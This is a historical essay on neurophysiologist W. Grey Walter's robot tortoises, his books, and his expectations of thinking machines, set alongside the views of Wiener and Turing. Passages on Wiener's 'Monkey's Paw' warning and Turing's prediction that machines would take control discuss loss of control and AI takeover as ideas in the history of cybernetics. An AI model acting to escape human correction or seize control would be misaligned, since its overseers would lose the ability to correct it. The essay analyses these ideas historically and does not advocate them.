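# Grey Walter's Expectations of Future Thinking Machines

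## Who Grey Walter was and how his two books came to be written

William Grey Walter (1910–1977) was a British neurophysiologist who spent most of his career recording the electrical activity of the brain. The public knew him for a pair of small robots, the "tortoises", which he built at home in Bristol and showed to the press in December 1949. He wrote about where such machines might lead in a popular science book, *The Living Brain* (1953), in a time-travel novel, *Further Outlook* (1956), and in articles, talks and essays up to the end of the 1960s. These texts are the main evidence for what he expected of thinking machines and whether he feared them. The books are less certain evidence than the rest, because one of his sons later stated that Walter's father wrote both of them.

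### Training, brain waves and politics

Walter's parents were journalists. His father, Karl, was working on the *Kansas City Star* when Grey was born, and the family moved to Britain during the First World War. Ray Cooper, the last director of the institute where Walter made his career, wrote Walter's entry in the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography, which a history website reprints as *Dr. W. Grey Walter (cont)*. According to Cooper, Walter began as a classicist at Westminster School, changed to science, and went to King's College, Cambridge, in 1928. He took a third in the first part of his degree and a first in physiology a year later. He stayed on to study nerve conduction and conditioned reflexes, the learned responses that the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had found in dogs. Boden recounts in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that Walter worked with some of Pavlov's students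 who were visiting, and briefly met Pavlov. This training influenced his machines, including CORA, the learning circuit he built in 1950, which formed associations of the kind Pavlov had studied.

The neurologist Frederick Golla then brought him to the Maudsley Hospital in London to try out the electroencephalogram (EEG), a new and rather suspect technique that records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In 1936 Walter found abnormal activity in a patient whom doctors had thought schizophrenic but who turned out to have a brain tumour. According to the Science Museum Group's *Walter, William Grey 1910 - 1977*, this was the first tumour detected by EEG. Over the next three years he recorded hundreds of patients and showed that people with epilepsy have abnormal brain waves between attacks as well as during them.

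In 1939 Golla became director of the new Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol and put Walter in charge of physiology. Walter worked there until 1970, when a road accident left him with severe brain damage and ended his career. In 1943 he built an analyser that sorted brain waves by frequency as they came in, and in 1950 the toposcope, an instrument for displaying their frequency and phase. In the early 1960s he discovered the "expectancy wave", a brain response linked to anticipation. He therefore came to intelligent machines from physiology and instrument-making rather than from computing, and he knew more about brains than about the machines he compared them with.

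He was also a performer. He spoke French, German and Italian, gave evidence in court as an expert witness, and appeared often on the BBC, including on *The Brains Trust*, a panel programme that discussed all sorts of questions. Hayward (2001), in *The Tortoise and the Love-Machine*, describes him as an expert in a doubtful technology who became a self-appointed mediator on subjects as different as crime detection, marriage counselling and international diplomacy. He put many speculations on record, but he made a good share of them to entertain a lay audience, so a joke to a reporter should carry less weight than a considered passage in an article.

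His politics changed over his lifetime but stayed on the left. According to Cooper, he supported the communists before and during the Second World War, and afterwards sympathised first with anarchism, which rejects rule from above, and then with syndicalism, which would have workers' unions run industry. He belonged to the Peace Pledge Union in the 1930s and to the Bristol branch of the Committee of 100, a direct-action group against nuclear weapons, in the 1960s. He was never a pacifist, and he served in the Home Guard. This history is a reason to look in his writing for worries about who owns powerful machines and who gives them orders, but it doesn't show that he had them.

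### Cybernetics and feedback

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book, from the Greek for "steersman". Walter had met Wiener in 1946 and at first found his views hard to absorb, but the two later became friends. Some British scientists felt that they had reached the same ideas independently during the war, and several of them, including Walter, met from 1949 in a London dining club called the Ratio Club. In a 1972 tribute, reproduced on a web page entitled *W. Grey Walter and Norbert Wiener*, Walter said the central principle of cybernetics was that the laws of guidance are similar, or even identical, in mice, men, machines and human communities.

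These very different things all rely on feedback, in which a system's output returns to influence its own action. Walter explained feedback in an essay on cybernetics for the March 1963 issue of the monthly *Anarchy*. He wrote that physiologists already knew it as reflex action, and that engineers found it new only because engineering was young. His household example was the water closet, which uses a device called a ball-cock. A ball floats on the water in the cistern, and an arm connects it to the inlet valve. When someone flushes, the ball drops with the water level and the valve opens. Water runs in and lifts the ball until the valve shuts. If the device fails, the cistern either stays empty or overflows.

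Walter then asked what controls what, since the ball-cock controls the water level and the water level also controls the ball-cock. He compared this with a plain tank under a tap. There the causes are clear, because even a slightly open tap will eventually make the tank overflow, but nothing about the arrangement reveals what the tank is for. A ball-cock is plainly meant to hold the water at a certain level, though cause and effect run in a circle. Walter thought this gave biologists a respectable way to talk about purpose, a subject they had avoided since Darwin. They could ask which quantity a feedback mechanism holds steady and what would happen if it stopped doing so. But an observer still needs evidence about what the designer had in mind, because someone who knew nothing of plumbing might think the flow of water was meant to regulate the height of the ball.

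The ball-cock is an example of negative feedback, which reduces an error. Positive feedback increases whatever is already happening. In notes from about 1960 on the tortoises, which Holland prints in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), Walter wrote that a system with positive feedback tends to run away to a limit set by the available power, and he gave an explosion as a dramatic example. These terms can mislead a modern reader, because "control" in cybernetics often means only regulation, and a system can "run away" in this sense without having aims of its own.

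### The tortoise

The tortoise was a three-wheeled machine under a loose shell, with two valves (vacuum tubes), two relays, two motors and a photoelectric cell. The cell turned with the steering column, so it always pointed in the same direction as the front wheel. In the dark, one motor kept the column turning while the other drove the machine forward at half speed, and the tortoise looped about the room. When a moderate light fell on the cell, the steering stopped and the machine drove toward the light at full speed, correcting its course when it drifted. Close to a bright lamp, the steering started again and the machine veered away. A knock on the shell closed a contact that made the circuit oscillate, and the tortoise butted, turned and recoiled until it was clear of the obstacle, without responding to light. Elsie, the second of the pair, could also return to a lighted hutch to recharge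 its batteries. Walter named the machine *Machina speculatrix* because it explored actively, whereas a typewriter or an electronic computer needed a person to operate it. To newspaper readers in 1949, a machine that acted on its own looked like the beginning of a mechanical mind, and Walter was the obvious person to ask what would come next.

Some press coverage exaggerated what the machine could do. Holland found the *Daily Express* report of December 1949 technically accurate, but another paper promised toys that could think, climb stairs and dance a jig, perhaps in time for Christmas 1950. A BBC newsreel followed in early 1950. Holland's analysis of the film shows that part of it runs at double speed, and that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for the last scene, in which Elsie heads straight for the hutch. The tortoises went on show at the Festival of Britain in 1951.

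### The two books and who wrote them

Duckworth published *The Living Brain* in London in 1953, and W. W. Norton published it in New York the same year. Penguin reissued it in 1961 as a Pelican paperback with a new preface, and Norton followed with a paperback in 1963. The page numbers differ between editions, since Duckworth's has 216 pages, Norton's hardback 311 and the Pelican 255. A passage that Hayward cites from page 194 of the 1953 text is on page 234 of the Pelican. Holland cites pages as high as 292, and only the Norton printing is that long.

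Duckworth published the novel in 1956 as *Further Outlook*, and Norton published it the same year as *The Curve of the Snowflake*. It uses a time machine to tell a history of the future up to 2056. The American title refers to the Koch snowflake, a mathematical curve that encloses a finite area with an infinitely long edge. The SF Encyclopedia's *Walter, W Grey* judges the book's view of the future to be fundamentally optimistic. Cooper calls the novel "not very successful" but credits *The Living Brain* with giving many people their first introduction to the brain.

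The doubt about authorship comes from Walter's eldest son, Nicolas, a journalist. In notes he prepared in 1990 for the Dictionary of National Biography, he wrote that Walter found sustained work difficult and that both books were "actually written by his father from his notes and conversations". Walter's father, Karl, was a newspaperman in his seventies when the books appeared. Holland and Boden both quote the statement, but from the same notes (Holland gave Boden a copy), so Nicolas is their only source for it. He was at most nineteen when *The Living Brain* came out, and his parents had separated in 1945, so he may have known of the arrangement only at second hand. But he did talk with Walter about work in those years, and recalled one such conversation from the spring of 1948. Cooper, in the dictionary entry, says simply that Walter "wrote two books".

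The best support for Nicolas's account is in *The Living Brain*, which Walter dedicated to his father, Karl, "with whom this book was happily written". Walter acknowledged joint work in print while both men were alive, but he did not say that Karl wrote the whole text, and the dedication covers only the first book. Holland thinks the arrangement may explain why much of the language seems more literary than scientific.

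It seems reasonable, then, to treat the ideas in *The Living Brain* as Walter's, but to be more careful about attributing the wording to him. According to Nicolas, the material came from Walter's notes and talk. Walter published the book under his own name and let it be republished eight years later. But a striking metaphor, or the exact strength of a warning, could be Karl's. This doubt matters a good deal when a claim rests on a single vivid phrase in the book, but hardly at all when Walter made the same point in an article or talk of his own.

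Political asides are the hardest to attribute, because Karl had an anarchist past too. A library catalogue lists a Karl Walter, very probably the same man, as main author of *The International Anarchist Congress, held at the Plancius Hall, Amsterdam*, a report on a 1907 meeting. According to the publisher's note to Nicolas Walter's *Damned Fools in Utopia*, both of Nicolas's grandfathers had known Peter Kropotkin, the Russian anarchist. A sentence against rulers and experts could therefore have come from either Karl or his son Grey. In the novel, a character's opinion may belong to neither of them.

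### Loss of control, misuse and dependence

Whether Walter feared intelligent machines depends on which worry is meant, and people tend to confuse three different ones. A missile can illustrate two of them. Boden notes Walter's own remark that his robots could be adapted to make a better "self-directing missile".

Loss of control means that machines act against the intentions of the people who made or run them, in a way those people cannot correct. An example would be a missile that turns back towards its launch crew and does not respond to its self-destruct signal.

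Misuse is harm that people do with an obedient machine. Here the missile works perfectly and destroys the city a government targeted. Better engineering would not help and might make things worse.

Dependence is harm to human abilities or freedom that comes from handing too much over to machines that work as intended. It can happen without anyone meaning harm. For example, a gun crew that has left its aiming to a reliable machine for ten years may find that none of its members can still aim.

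A machine that fails, even in an alarming and lifelike way, counts as a loss of control only if the people responsible can't fix it. A stuck ball-cock floods the bathroom against everyone's wishes, but the householder can turn off the water and call a plumber. If a dictator governs with the help of thinking machines that do as they are told, that is misuse rather than loss of control, however intelligent the machines are.

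## Predictions and warnings before the book, 1947 to 1951

Walter was describing lifelike machines to reporters before he had built any. In February 1948 the *Daily Express* reported that he had made a robot tortoise that liked company, recognised voices and came to heel. He corrected this the same day, saying that such a machine "should be possible" in theory and that he planned to make one if he had the time. In May he described the tortoise in more detail to the Associated Press. It would lumber up to someone standing by the fire and nestle against their leg. If the person exclaimed in surprise, it would hide under the sofa, and a low whistle would bring it back. Walter said he would challenge anyone to tell whether it was alive without watching it for a long time. The web page *M. speculatrix* reproduces this account and the earlier reports. An Australian newspaper story, *This Toy Tortoise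 Begs and Sulks*, presented the tortoise as already built and described it moaning in the cold and purring at silk stockings.

The two tortoises Walter showed in December 1949 could do only a little of this. They looked for light and got around furniture, but they were deaf, and the response to a whistle came later, with CORA. The worst behaviour in the 1948 stories was sulking, which would make a tortoise useless for a while, though its owner could still pick it up and switch it off. The *Express* said the sulking could last for days if someone teased the tortoise or gave it too many contradictory instructions.

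According to Holland, Nicolas Walter was certain that his father mentioned no robots when they discussed his work in the spring of 1948. Yet Walter was talking to newspapers about one in February and again in May. Nicolas may have remembered the conversation correctly, but he evidently did not hear about everything his father was planning.

### The forecasting brain

The most ambitious machine Walter is recorded as describing in these years was an electronic brain of 10,000 cells that would predict the future of nations. He spoke about it to a Rotary meeting in Bristol some time before 14 November 1949, when a New Zealand newspaper, the Grey River Argus, reported the talk in *Brain Thinks with 10,000 Cells* (1949). No British report has turned up to check this one against. The item is under 200 words and mostly paraphrase, and a sub-editor could easily have exaggerated Walter's claims.

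According to the Grey River Argus, Walter said that British scientists had discussed building such a brain and that he understood preliminary consultations had begun. They would test it by feeding in figures on food production, prices, church-going, taxation and hundreds of other factors that govern people's lives. They would then only have to "keep on turning the handle" to get forecasts. His example was a five-year forecast of the effect of devaluing the pound. The government had devalued it that September.

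The number of cells is less fanciful than it sounds. Walter counted two cells in the tortoise and ten thousand million in the human brain, so the forecasting brain would have had about a millionth as many as a person's. If a cell meant roughly what it did in the tortoise, a valve with its relay, then the American computer ENIAC was already bigger, with about 18,000 valves. Britain also had working computers by then. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) dates the Manchester prototype to April 1949 and Cambridge's EDSAC to May. But nobody had a theory connecting church-going with the price of food, and turning a handle would not produce one.

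Walter then warned that an unscrupulous nation that owned such a brain could bring about a disaster and might end in "self-destruction". He feared misuse. The brain in the story works correctly, has no aims, and only answers when someone turns the handle. The danger depends entirely on who owns it, and a more accurate machine would increase the danger.

It is less clear why the unscrupulous nation should destroy itself rather than its neighbours. Perhaps Walter thought that a government able to see further ahead than its rivals would be tempted into a war it could not survive. But an accurate machine should have forecast that too, so the government would be at fault for either not requesting the forecast or ignoring it. One could also read this as a worry about dependence, because a country that governs by turning a handle has given up some of its judgement, but nothing in the newspaper item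 suggests that Walter raised it.

### Missiles and learning machines

Between 1950 and 1953, Walter remarked that his robots could be adapted as a better "self-directing missile". Boden quotes the remark as an aside, after explaining that he built the machines to help explain living organisms. Boden cites three of his texts together as the source: an article in the magazine *Discovery* for March 1950, another in *Scientific American* that May, and *The Living Brain*. It is therefore unclear which text the remark first appeared in.

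Walter traced the idea of a goal-seeking machine to a wartime talk with Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who was studying how air gunners aimed. Craik had come to use the Burden Institute's automatic analyser on some complicated curves of aiming errors. As Holland reports from *The Living Brain*, both men were thinking about goal-seeking missiles and scanning devices, and Walter later combined the two ideas in a model animal, the tortoise. A tortoise correcting its course as it drives toward a lamp is doing much the same job as a homing missile. However, the tortoise veered away from a bright lamp at close range, and a missile would have to keep going until it hit its target.

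In the words Boden quotes, Walter points out a use for his machines and doesn't sound alarmed by it. He says that the device would make a better missile, so he obviously knew it could kill people, but the remark doesn't show whether this troubled him. Nor is it evidence that he expected the missile to choose its own targets.

The *Scientific American* articles dealt with nearer prospects. In the first, "An Imitation of Life" (May 1950), Walter contrasted his tortoises with the big electronic calculators. He called the calculator a parasite because it relied on a human host to feed and stimulate it, while most animals are free. The tortoises were crude, but he thought they gave an eerie impression of purpose and independence. He expected the next models to have memory circuits that stored associations as electrical oscillations. These models would learn simple tricks, forget them slowly, and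 relearn them faster. He noted that a machine with two senses and a learning circuit could fall into something like a neurotic conflict.

The sequel, *A Machine that Learns*, in Scientific American for August 1951, introduced *Machina docilis* as the descendant of the tortoise. Its learning circuit was CORA, the conditioned reflex analogue. According to Boden, the experimenter trained the machine by repeatedly blowing a whistle just before flashing a light. The machine already approached lights, and after enough pairings it approached when it heard the whistle alone. If the whistle instead came just before a collision, the machine learned to move away when it heard the whistle. The association faded unless the experimenter occasionally paired the two signals again.

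Both articles discussed only the next model or two, which were meant to imitate animals better. But learning matters for control, because the builder of *Machina docilis* gave it the ability to form associations, and its later experience determined which ones it formed. Such a machine can behave in ways that nobody chose in advance, and by 1950 Norbert Wiener was warning in print about where that might lead.

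### Wiener on slaves and wishes

Wiener's *Cybernetics* was widely read despite its mathematics. Time's review, *In Man's Image*, reported that thousands were trying to get through it. In the introduction, Wiener warned that automatic machinery would give the human race a new set of mechanical slaves. Using them would avoid the cruelty of human slavery but have most of its economic effects, because anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept the conditions of slave labour. He thought the next industrial revolution would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions, as the first had devalued the human arm, until a person of ordinary ability might have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. His answer was a society based on something other than buying and selling. He did not expect to get one quickly, and he wrote that he was handing the new science over to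 the world of Belsen and Hiroshima.

In this argument, the machine slaves do exactly what their owners want, and people who own no machines are worse off as a result. This danger is closest to dependence, though greedy owners could also misuse the machines.

*The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) gives a different warning, about machines that do literally what people tell them. Wiener explained it with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple are given a magic paw that grants three wishes. They wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company is offering £200 in compensation. They wish for him to come back, hear something knocking at the door, and use the third wish to send it away. The paw grants what they asked for, regardless of what they would have wanted if they had thought about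 it.

Wiener argued that a decision-making machine that can't learn is just as literal-minded. People should not let it decide how they act until they have examined its rules and accepted them. A machine that can learn is not automatically safer, because nothing ensures that it will make the decisions its owners would have made. The fear here is that people could lose control of a machine even if it never rebels and has no wishes of its own. The operator gives a bad instruction, or the machine learns a bad rule, and by the time anyone notices, it may be too late to correct the mistake.

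Other experts found the machines' literal obedience comforting. In May 1951 the mathematician Douglas Hartree told BBC listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", so they should not imagine it was thinking for itself. Jones finds repeated assurances of this kind in the BBC's talks on computers. American experts also disagreed over the comparison with brains. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) contrasted Wiener, who saw a startling similarity between the machines and the brain, with Howard Aiken of Harvard, who said they could no more think than a stone. Wiener's warning about wishes holds even if Aiken was right that the machines could not think.

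*The Human Use of Human Beings* also discusses a machine very like the one in Walter's Rotary talk. Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, had reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948 and imagined a machine for governing. It would collect data on people and markets, predict how situations were likely to develop, and make the state that owned it the best-informed player in every game. Wiener thought the machine too crude to take over by itself. He was more afraid that a person or group would use it to increase their control over everyone else. Wiener and Walter thus both worried mainly about the owners of forecasting machines. There is no sign that Walter had read Dubarle, and he could easily have reached the idea on his own.

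Walter first met Wiener in 1946 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while Walter was in Boston for the installation of one of his brain-wave analysers. *W. Grey Walter and Norbert Wiener* reproduces a 1969 recollection in which Walter said he was "quite put out" to hear Wiener explaining the theory of frequency analysis as if it were new, when Walter's own machine was already doing it almost next door. Wiener fell asleep when Walter's turn came to describe the machine.

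Wiener came to Bristol in June 1947. The next day Walter wrote about the visit to Edgar Adrian, the Cambridge physiologist under whom he had studied. He found Wiener's views "somewhat difficult to absorb", and said that Wiener's American group was thinking on much the same lines as Craik, "but with much less sparkle and humour". Craik had died in 1945, and some of Walter's coolness may be loyalty to a dead friend. Wiener's thank-you letter, which Boden quotes, was much warmer. Walter's letter, which people sometimes cite as his opinion of Wiener, gives an early opinion. It can't be a response to the warnings about slaves and wishes, which Wiener had not yet published.

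In January 1947, however, the *Atlantic Monthly* had printed Wiener's refusal to send a copy of a wartime paper to a researcher working on guided missiles for an aircraft company. Wiener wrote that he would publish no more work that might do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists. Walter's remark about a better missile, a few years later, sounds casual by comparison. Walter knew Wiener's views by 1963, when he wrote in his *Anarchy* essay that the military uses of Wiener's skill had powerfully repelled Wiener.

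Walter and Wiener met again in Paris in January 1951, at a conference on calculating machines and human thought. Carpenter (2018), in *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*, lists both as speakers, Walter presenting his tortoises and Wiener discussing machines and the perception of form. Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* was in print by then. In his 1969 recollection, Walter mentions the passage in which Wiener compares the tortoise with his own light-seeking "moth", so he did eventually read the book. He compared the two designs, saying that the moth, given two lights, would drive between them and miss both, whereas the tortoise's scanning eye would settle on one. He also wrote that Wiener seemed deaf to practical necessities in some of his theories. In the passages reproduced from these recollections, Walter does not discuss the monkey's paw or the mechanical slaves.

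### Turing and the Ratio Club

Walter also regularly met British scientists who thought about mechanical minds. On 27 July 1949 the neurologist John Bates wrote to him proposing what became the Ratio Club, for people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Husbands and Holland print the letter in *The Ratio Club*. Bates wanted meetings with a simple meal, easy chairs, a blackboard and an unprepared talk, at five shillings a head excluding drinks. Professors could not join, in case their rank inhibited the argument. Walter accepted by return of post and suggested timing the first meeting for a visit by his friend Warren McCulloch, an American brain scientist. Wiener was also invited and meant to come at least once, but travel difficulties and poor health seem to have prevented it.

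The club first met in mid-September 1949, in a basement under the nurses' quarters of a London hospital. Walter missed the meeting because his wife had just had a son (Husbands and Holland, 2012, *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*). Alan Turing joined immediately afterwards. He was a mathematician at Manchester University who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer before the war and broken German codes during it. In December 1950 he gave the club a talk called "Educating a Digital Computer". The title fits his proposal, published that October in the journal *Mind*, that engineers should build something like a child's mind and teach it instead of programming an adult intelligence.

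Turing went further in a BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He argued that if real brains are a sort of machine, then a suitably programmed digital computer could behave like a brain, though he admitted that existing programs came nowhere near it. He said that speakers on this subject usually comforted the audience by naming some human quality that no machine could imitate, but that he could not do so because he did not believe in any such limit. He warned that a machine that could think might think better than people do. Even if people kept it in its place by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought that this would almost certainly happen within a thousand years if it happened at all. He considered the danger remote but close enough to cause anxiety.

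He was blunter in "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", a talk written around the same time for a Manchester discussion group. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would soon outstrip our feeble powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his audience to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which a people have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve into their masters.

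Turing was predicting that people would lose control of the machines entirely, which goes beyond Wiener's warning about machines that carry out instructions literally. He gave reasons for thinking that machines would become cleverer than people, but hardly any for thinking that they would then take charge. A very clever machine might have no interest in ruling, or no means of doing it. Turing may have been partly joking, though he did not withdraw the prediction. He added that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but that this fear was probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

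Walter could have come across this argument, though it is hard to show that he did. The broadcast went out on the Third Programme, the BBC's most intellectual network. Jones cites an estimate that the network had about one per cent of the radio audience in 1949. The Manchester talk stayed unpublished until Turing's mother printed it in her 1959 biography of him. If Walter heard such ideas, it was most likely at the Ratio Club. Besides Turing, its members included I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Carpenter writes that Turing met Walter during 1950, so they had the opportunity to talk before the broadcast. No comment by Walter on Turing's prediction has turned up from these years.

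## What The Living Brain says machines can do and how they fail

Walter's longest account of his own machines is in *The Living Brain* (1953). Chapter 5, "Totems, Toys, and Tools", explains why he built the tortoises and what a lifelike machine ought to be able to do. Chapter 7, "The Seven Steps from Chance to Meaning", covers learning and how a machine that learns can break down. Both chapters are mainly about brains. Walter built machines to test ideas about how brains work, so readers have to infer much of what he expected of future machines from what he wrote about the ones he had.

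### Images, models and Frankenstein

Walter began chapter 5 with magical and mechanical images of life and why they impress people. A magical image copies the appearance of a living thing. A wax doll, for example, may look like somebody's enemy but doesn't do anything. Rettschlag's *Maschinenverhalten. Die kybernetischen Schildkröten von Grey Walter* contrasts Walter with the inventors of early mechanical animals. Walter cared little about his models' shape and wanted them to work on some of the same principles as an organism. Holland quotes his rule: "Not in looks, but in action, the model must resemble an animal."

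A working model is useful to a scientist because, unlike a wax doll, it can fail, and its failure can show that an idea is wrong. Someone who thinks that animals find things by scanning can build a machine that scans and see whether it reaches a lamp.

The heading "Some realities of Frankenstein" appears a little further on. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature that later kills people he loves, and by 1953 his name was shorthand for an invention that turns on its inventor. The topics around the heading suggest that Walter was discussing a practical problem rather than that fear. The next topic is a new question for brain physiology, and according to Holland, Walter led up to his new approach by explaining why he saw no prospect of building a full-size working model of the brain. With ten thousand million units, the model would be too large and expensive and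 would use too much power. If each unit were a valve drawing one watt, it would need ten thousand megawatts, or the output of about ten large power stations.

Walter probably meant these realities. Anyone trying to build a creature like Frankenstein's in 1953 would have struggled to pay for the electricity long before the creature became a danger. The heading doesn't show what Walter thought about the creature's revenge, and the passages that Holland, Boden and Rettschlag quote from the chapter don't mention it.

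### Seven modes for two cells

To get around the problem of size, Walter asked whether the brain's abilities depend less on the number of its cells than on "the richness of their interconnexion". If they do, a model with only two or three cells should behave in interesting ways. He liked this idea partly because he could test it, since a laboratory that had made the brain-wave analyser and the toposcope could easily build such a model.

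A single cell is either active or inactive, so it has two possible modes. For two cells, A and B, Walter counted seven. He used small letters for the behaviour that each cell produces:

| Mode | What the cells are doing | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| O | Neither is active | Nothing |
| A | Only A is active | Behaviour a |
| B | Only B is active | Behaviour b |
| A+B | Both are active, independently | a and b mixed together |
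| A→B | A drives B | b, under the control of A |
| A←B | B drives A | a, under the control of B |
| A↔B | Each drives the other | a and b in alternation |

An observer can recognise the first four modes just by watching, but the last three are harder. For instance, the machine shows behaviour b both when B acts alone and when A drives it. To tell these two cases apart, someone has to interfere, perhaps by disconnecting A and seeing whether b stops. Walter called this "dissecting out the arrows".

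The tortoise has something very like the seventh mode. The oscillation that gets it past obstacles starts when a switch feeds the output of the second valve back to the first. This extra connection gives the machine a new way of behaving with the same valves and motors. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to the book, says the machine spends about a third of each cycle steering hard and pushing gently, and two-thirds pushing hard and steering gently. He also pointed out that reversing the connections of the photocell would reverse the effect of light.

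Holland's quotations from the chapter include no general formula, but it isn't hard to work one out from the list. Suppose that a machine has $n$ cells and that $k$ of them are active. Each active cell may or may not drive each of the other active cells, so there are $k(k-1)$ possible arrows and $2^{k(k-1)}$ ways of choosing which arrows to include. The total number of modes is the sum over every choice of active cells:

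$$M(n)=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,2^{k(k-1)}$$

This gives 2 modes for one cell and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 for two, as it should. For three cells it gives 1 + 3 + 12 + 64 = 80. For six cells it gives 1,080,096,067. A machine that spent one second in each of these modes would need about 34 years to go through them all.

Walter put the number of different ways to connect 1,000 cells at about $10^{300,000}$. The formula gives roughly $10^{300,729}$, so he was evidently counting in much the same way. He may have used the simpler expression $2^{n^2-n}$, which counts only the patterns of arrows when every cell is active and gives practically the same result for large numbers of cells.

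### What the count shows

Walter thought this number of responses would be enough for any conceivable individual. But a forecast of machine intelligence needs more than a large number of patterns, since a pack of 52 cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possible orders and no intelligence.

One weak point is the link between patterns and behaviour. Holland explains that Walter began by supposing that each pattern of connections could be made to produce a different response. In a real machine, many patterns would produce the same response, and many others would produce nothing useful. Walter allowed for some of this, saying there would still be enough patterns after excluding many millions as "lethal or ineffective". But subtracting many millions from a number with 300,000 digits makes no noticeable difference. He needed to know what share of the patterns is useful, which he couldn't learn by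 counting them.

Even if a fair number of the patterns are good, the machine has to find one. A machine that had tried a billion patterns every second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than $10^{27}$ by now. It needs a way to reach a suitable pattern without going through the others, so it must learn, or someone must design it well. The interconnection argument supplies neither a learning method nor a design, though chapter 7 makes a start on learning.

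Walter also knew that complicated behaviour can look more intelligent than it is. In his notes of about 1960, which Holland prints, he described how the tortoise behaved when it saw a light across a floor covered with small, movable obstacles. It butted them aside as it wandered about, and sometimes seemed to arrange them neatly against the wall. Walter wrote that this tidying "looks very sensible" but comes from the interaction of elementary reflexes.

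The argument gives a good reason to expect varied behaviour from a small number of parts. It also weakens the objection to intelligent machines that nothing interesting could happen with fewer than ten thousand million components. It doesn't show that this behaviour will lead to intelligence, or when.

A six-cell machine would be hard to control, because nobody could list in advance what it might do in each of a thousand million modes, and watching it wouldn't always reveal which mode it was in. Walter saw this unpredictability as one of the things a good model needed, though a present-day engineer would probably see it as a problem.

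### What a lifelike machine should have

Walter lists thirteen attributes that the model must have at least in some measure. The first two are exploration and curiosity, and the third is free will, but only "in the sense of unpredictability". Next are goal-seeking, self-regulation and the avoidance of dilemmas. Another six concern learning: foresight, memory, learning itself, forgetting, the association of ideas and the recognition of forms. The last is what he called "the elements of social accommodation". Holland points out that the six learning attributes belong to CORA, so the tortoise alone had at most seven. He adds that Walter didn't treat the list as fixed and often added other animal-like attributes.

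The thirteen attributes listed are those of an animal. They do not include language, arithmetic, reasoning or obedience, so a machine could have all thirteen without being useful to anyone.

Walter compared the tortoise with the "homeostat", which the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, another member of the Ratio Club, had built in 1948. The homeostat was good at self-regulation, adapting to outside disturbances until it was stable again, but it didn't go looking for anything. Walter nicknamed it *Machina sopora*, the sleepy machine. In Rettschlag's account, he compared it to a cat or dog by the fire, which moves only when someone disturbs it, then systematically finds a new comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

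Some of the grander words on the list have modest meanings. Walter used "dilemma" to mean the situation of Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that starves because it stands exactly between two identical bales of hay. Unlike Wiener's moth, the tortoise escapes because its scanning eye settles on one light. In the notes of about 1960, Walter concluded that being able to choose "does not depend on any mysterious power", only on an ability to change one's point of view. He didn't say that the tortoise chooses as a person does. In a German radio talk of 1963, which Rettschlag quotes, he said that if free will is more than what happens inside the tortoise, people need a better definition of it than the ability to choose between two equal alternatives.

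This is a reasonable challenge to philosophers, but it makes the list a poor guide to how advanced machines were. A reader told that Walter's machine had free will, foresight and curiosity would imagine something far more capable than a device that searches for lamps.

The same contrast between a lifelike machine and a useful one explains Walter's remark about missiles. In the appendix on the tortoise's design, he says that two photocells would make the model a better "self-directing missile" but a worse animal. It would follow its beam more closely, but someone would first have to aim it roughly in the right direction. It would no longer search its surroundings, and it would get stuck between two equal lights. In context, the remark is technical advice to people building their own tortoises rather than a boast about weapons. Walter evidently thought that making the machine a better weapon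 meant removing some of the independence he had worked to give it. The missile would depend on whoever aimed it, so the danger the remark suggests is misuse.

### Quarrelling tortoises

Some of the tortoise's behaviour surprised Walter. He had fitted its small headlamp only to show whether the steering motor was running. According to a recollection that Rettschlag quotes, a tortoise wandered one evening into the hall of his house, where a mirror was leaning against the wall. Walter heard a strange squealing, thought something was seriously wrong with the machine, and hurried out to find it jigging in front of the mirror. It had responded to the reflection of its own lamp, which went out as soon as the machine detected it and then came on again. Walter argued that a biologist who saw an animal do this could fairly take it as evidence of self-recognition.

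Two tortoises affected each other similarly, because each turned off its own lamp when it detected the other's. "Accomplishments of an Artefact", a typescript that Walter either wrote or approved, describes the result as a stately circling movement like a minuet. When someone turned on the light in the feeding hutch, both machines headed for it and got in each other's way, which the typescript calls "ruthless competition".

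Holland questions the evidence. The photographs that seem to go with these descriptions are long exposures, in which candles on the tortoises' backs trace their paths. The candles were bright enough to attract a tortoise, so they probably caused at least part of the minuet. In the mirror photograph, Elsie seems to be approaching the reflected candle, bumping into the glass and approaching again. A real mirror dance may well have happened, but this picture doesn't show it. Rettschlag also quotes a simpler objection to the social behaviour from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who said that a machine can want hardly anything except its source of energy, so if every machine goes to the same place they are bound to collide.

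Walter comments on the competition in the German translation of *The Living Brain*, which Rettschlag uses. He says that the breakdown of the tortoises' social behaviour imitates some of the less attractive features of animal and human society almost embarrassingly well. He blames their creator, who he says could easily give them an extra circuit to act in an emergency as a kind of "women and children first" reflex.

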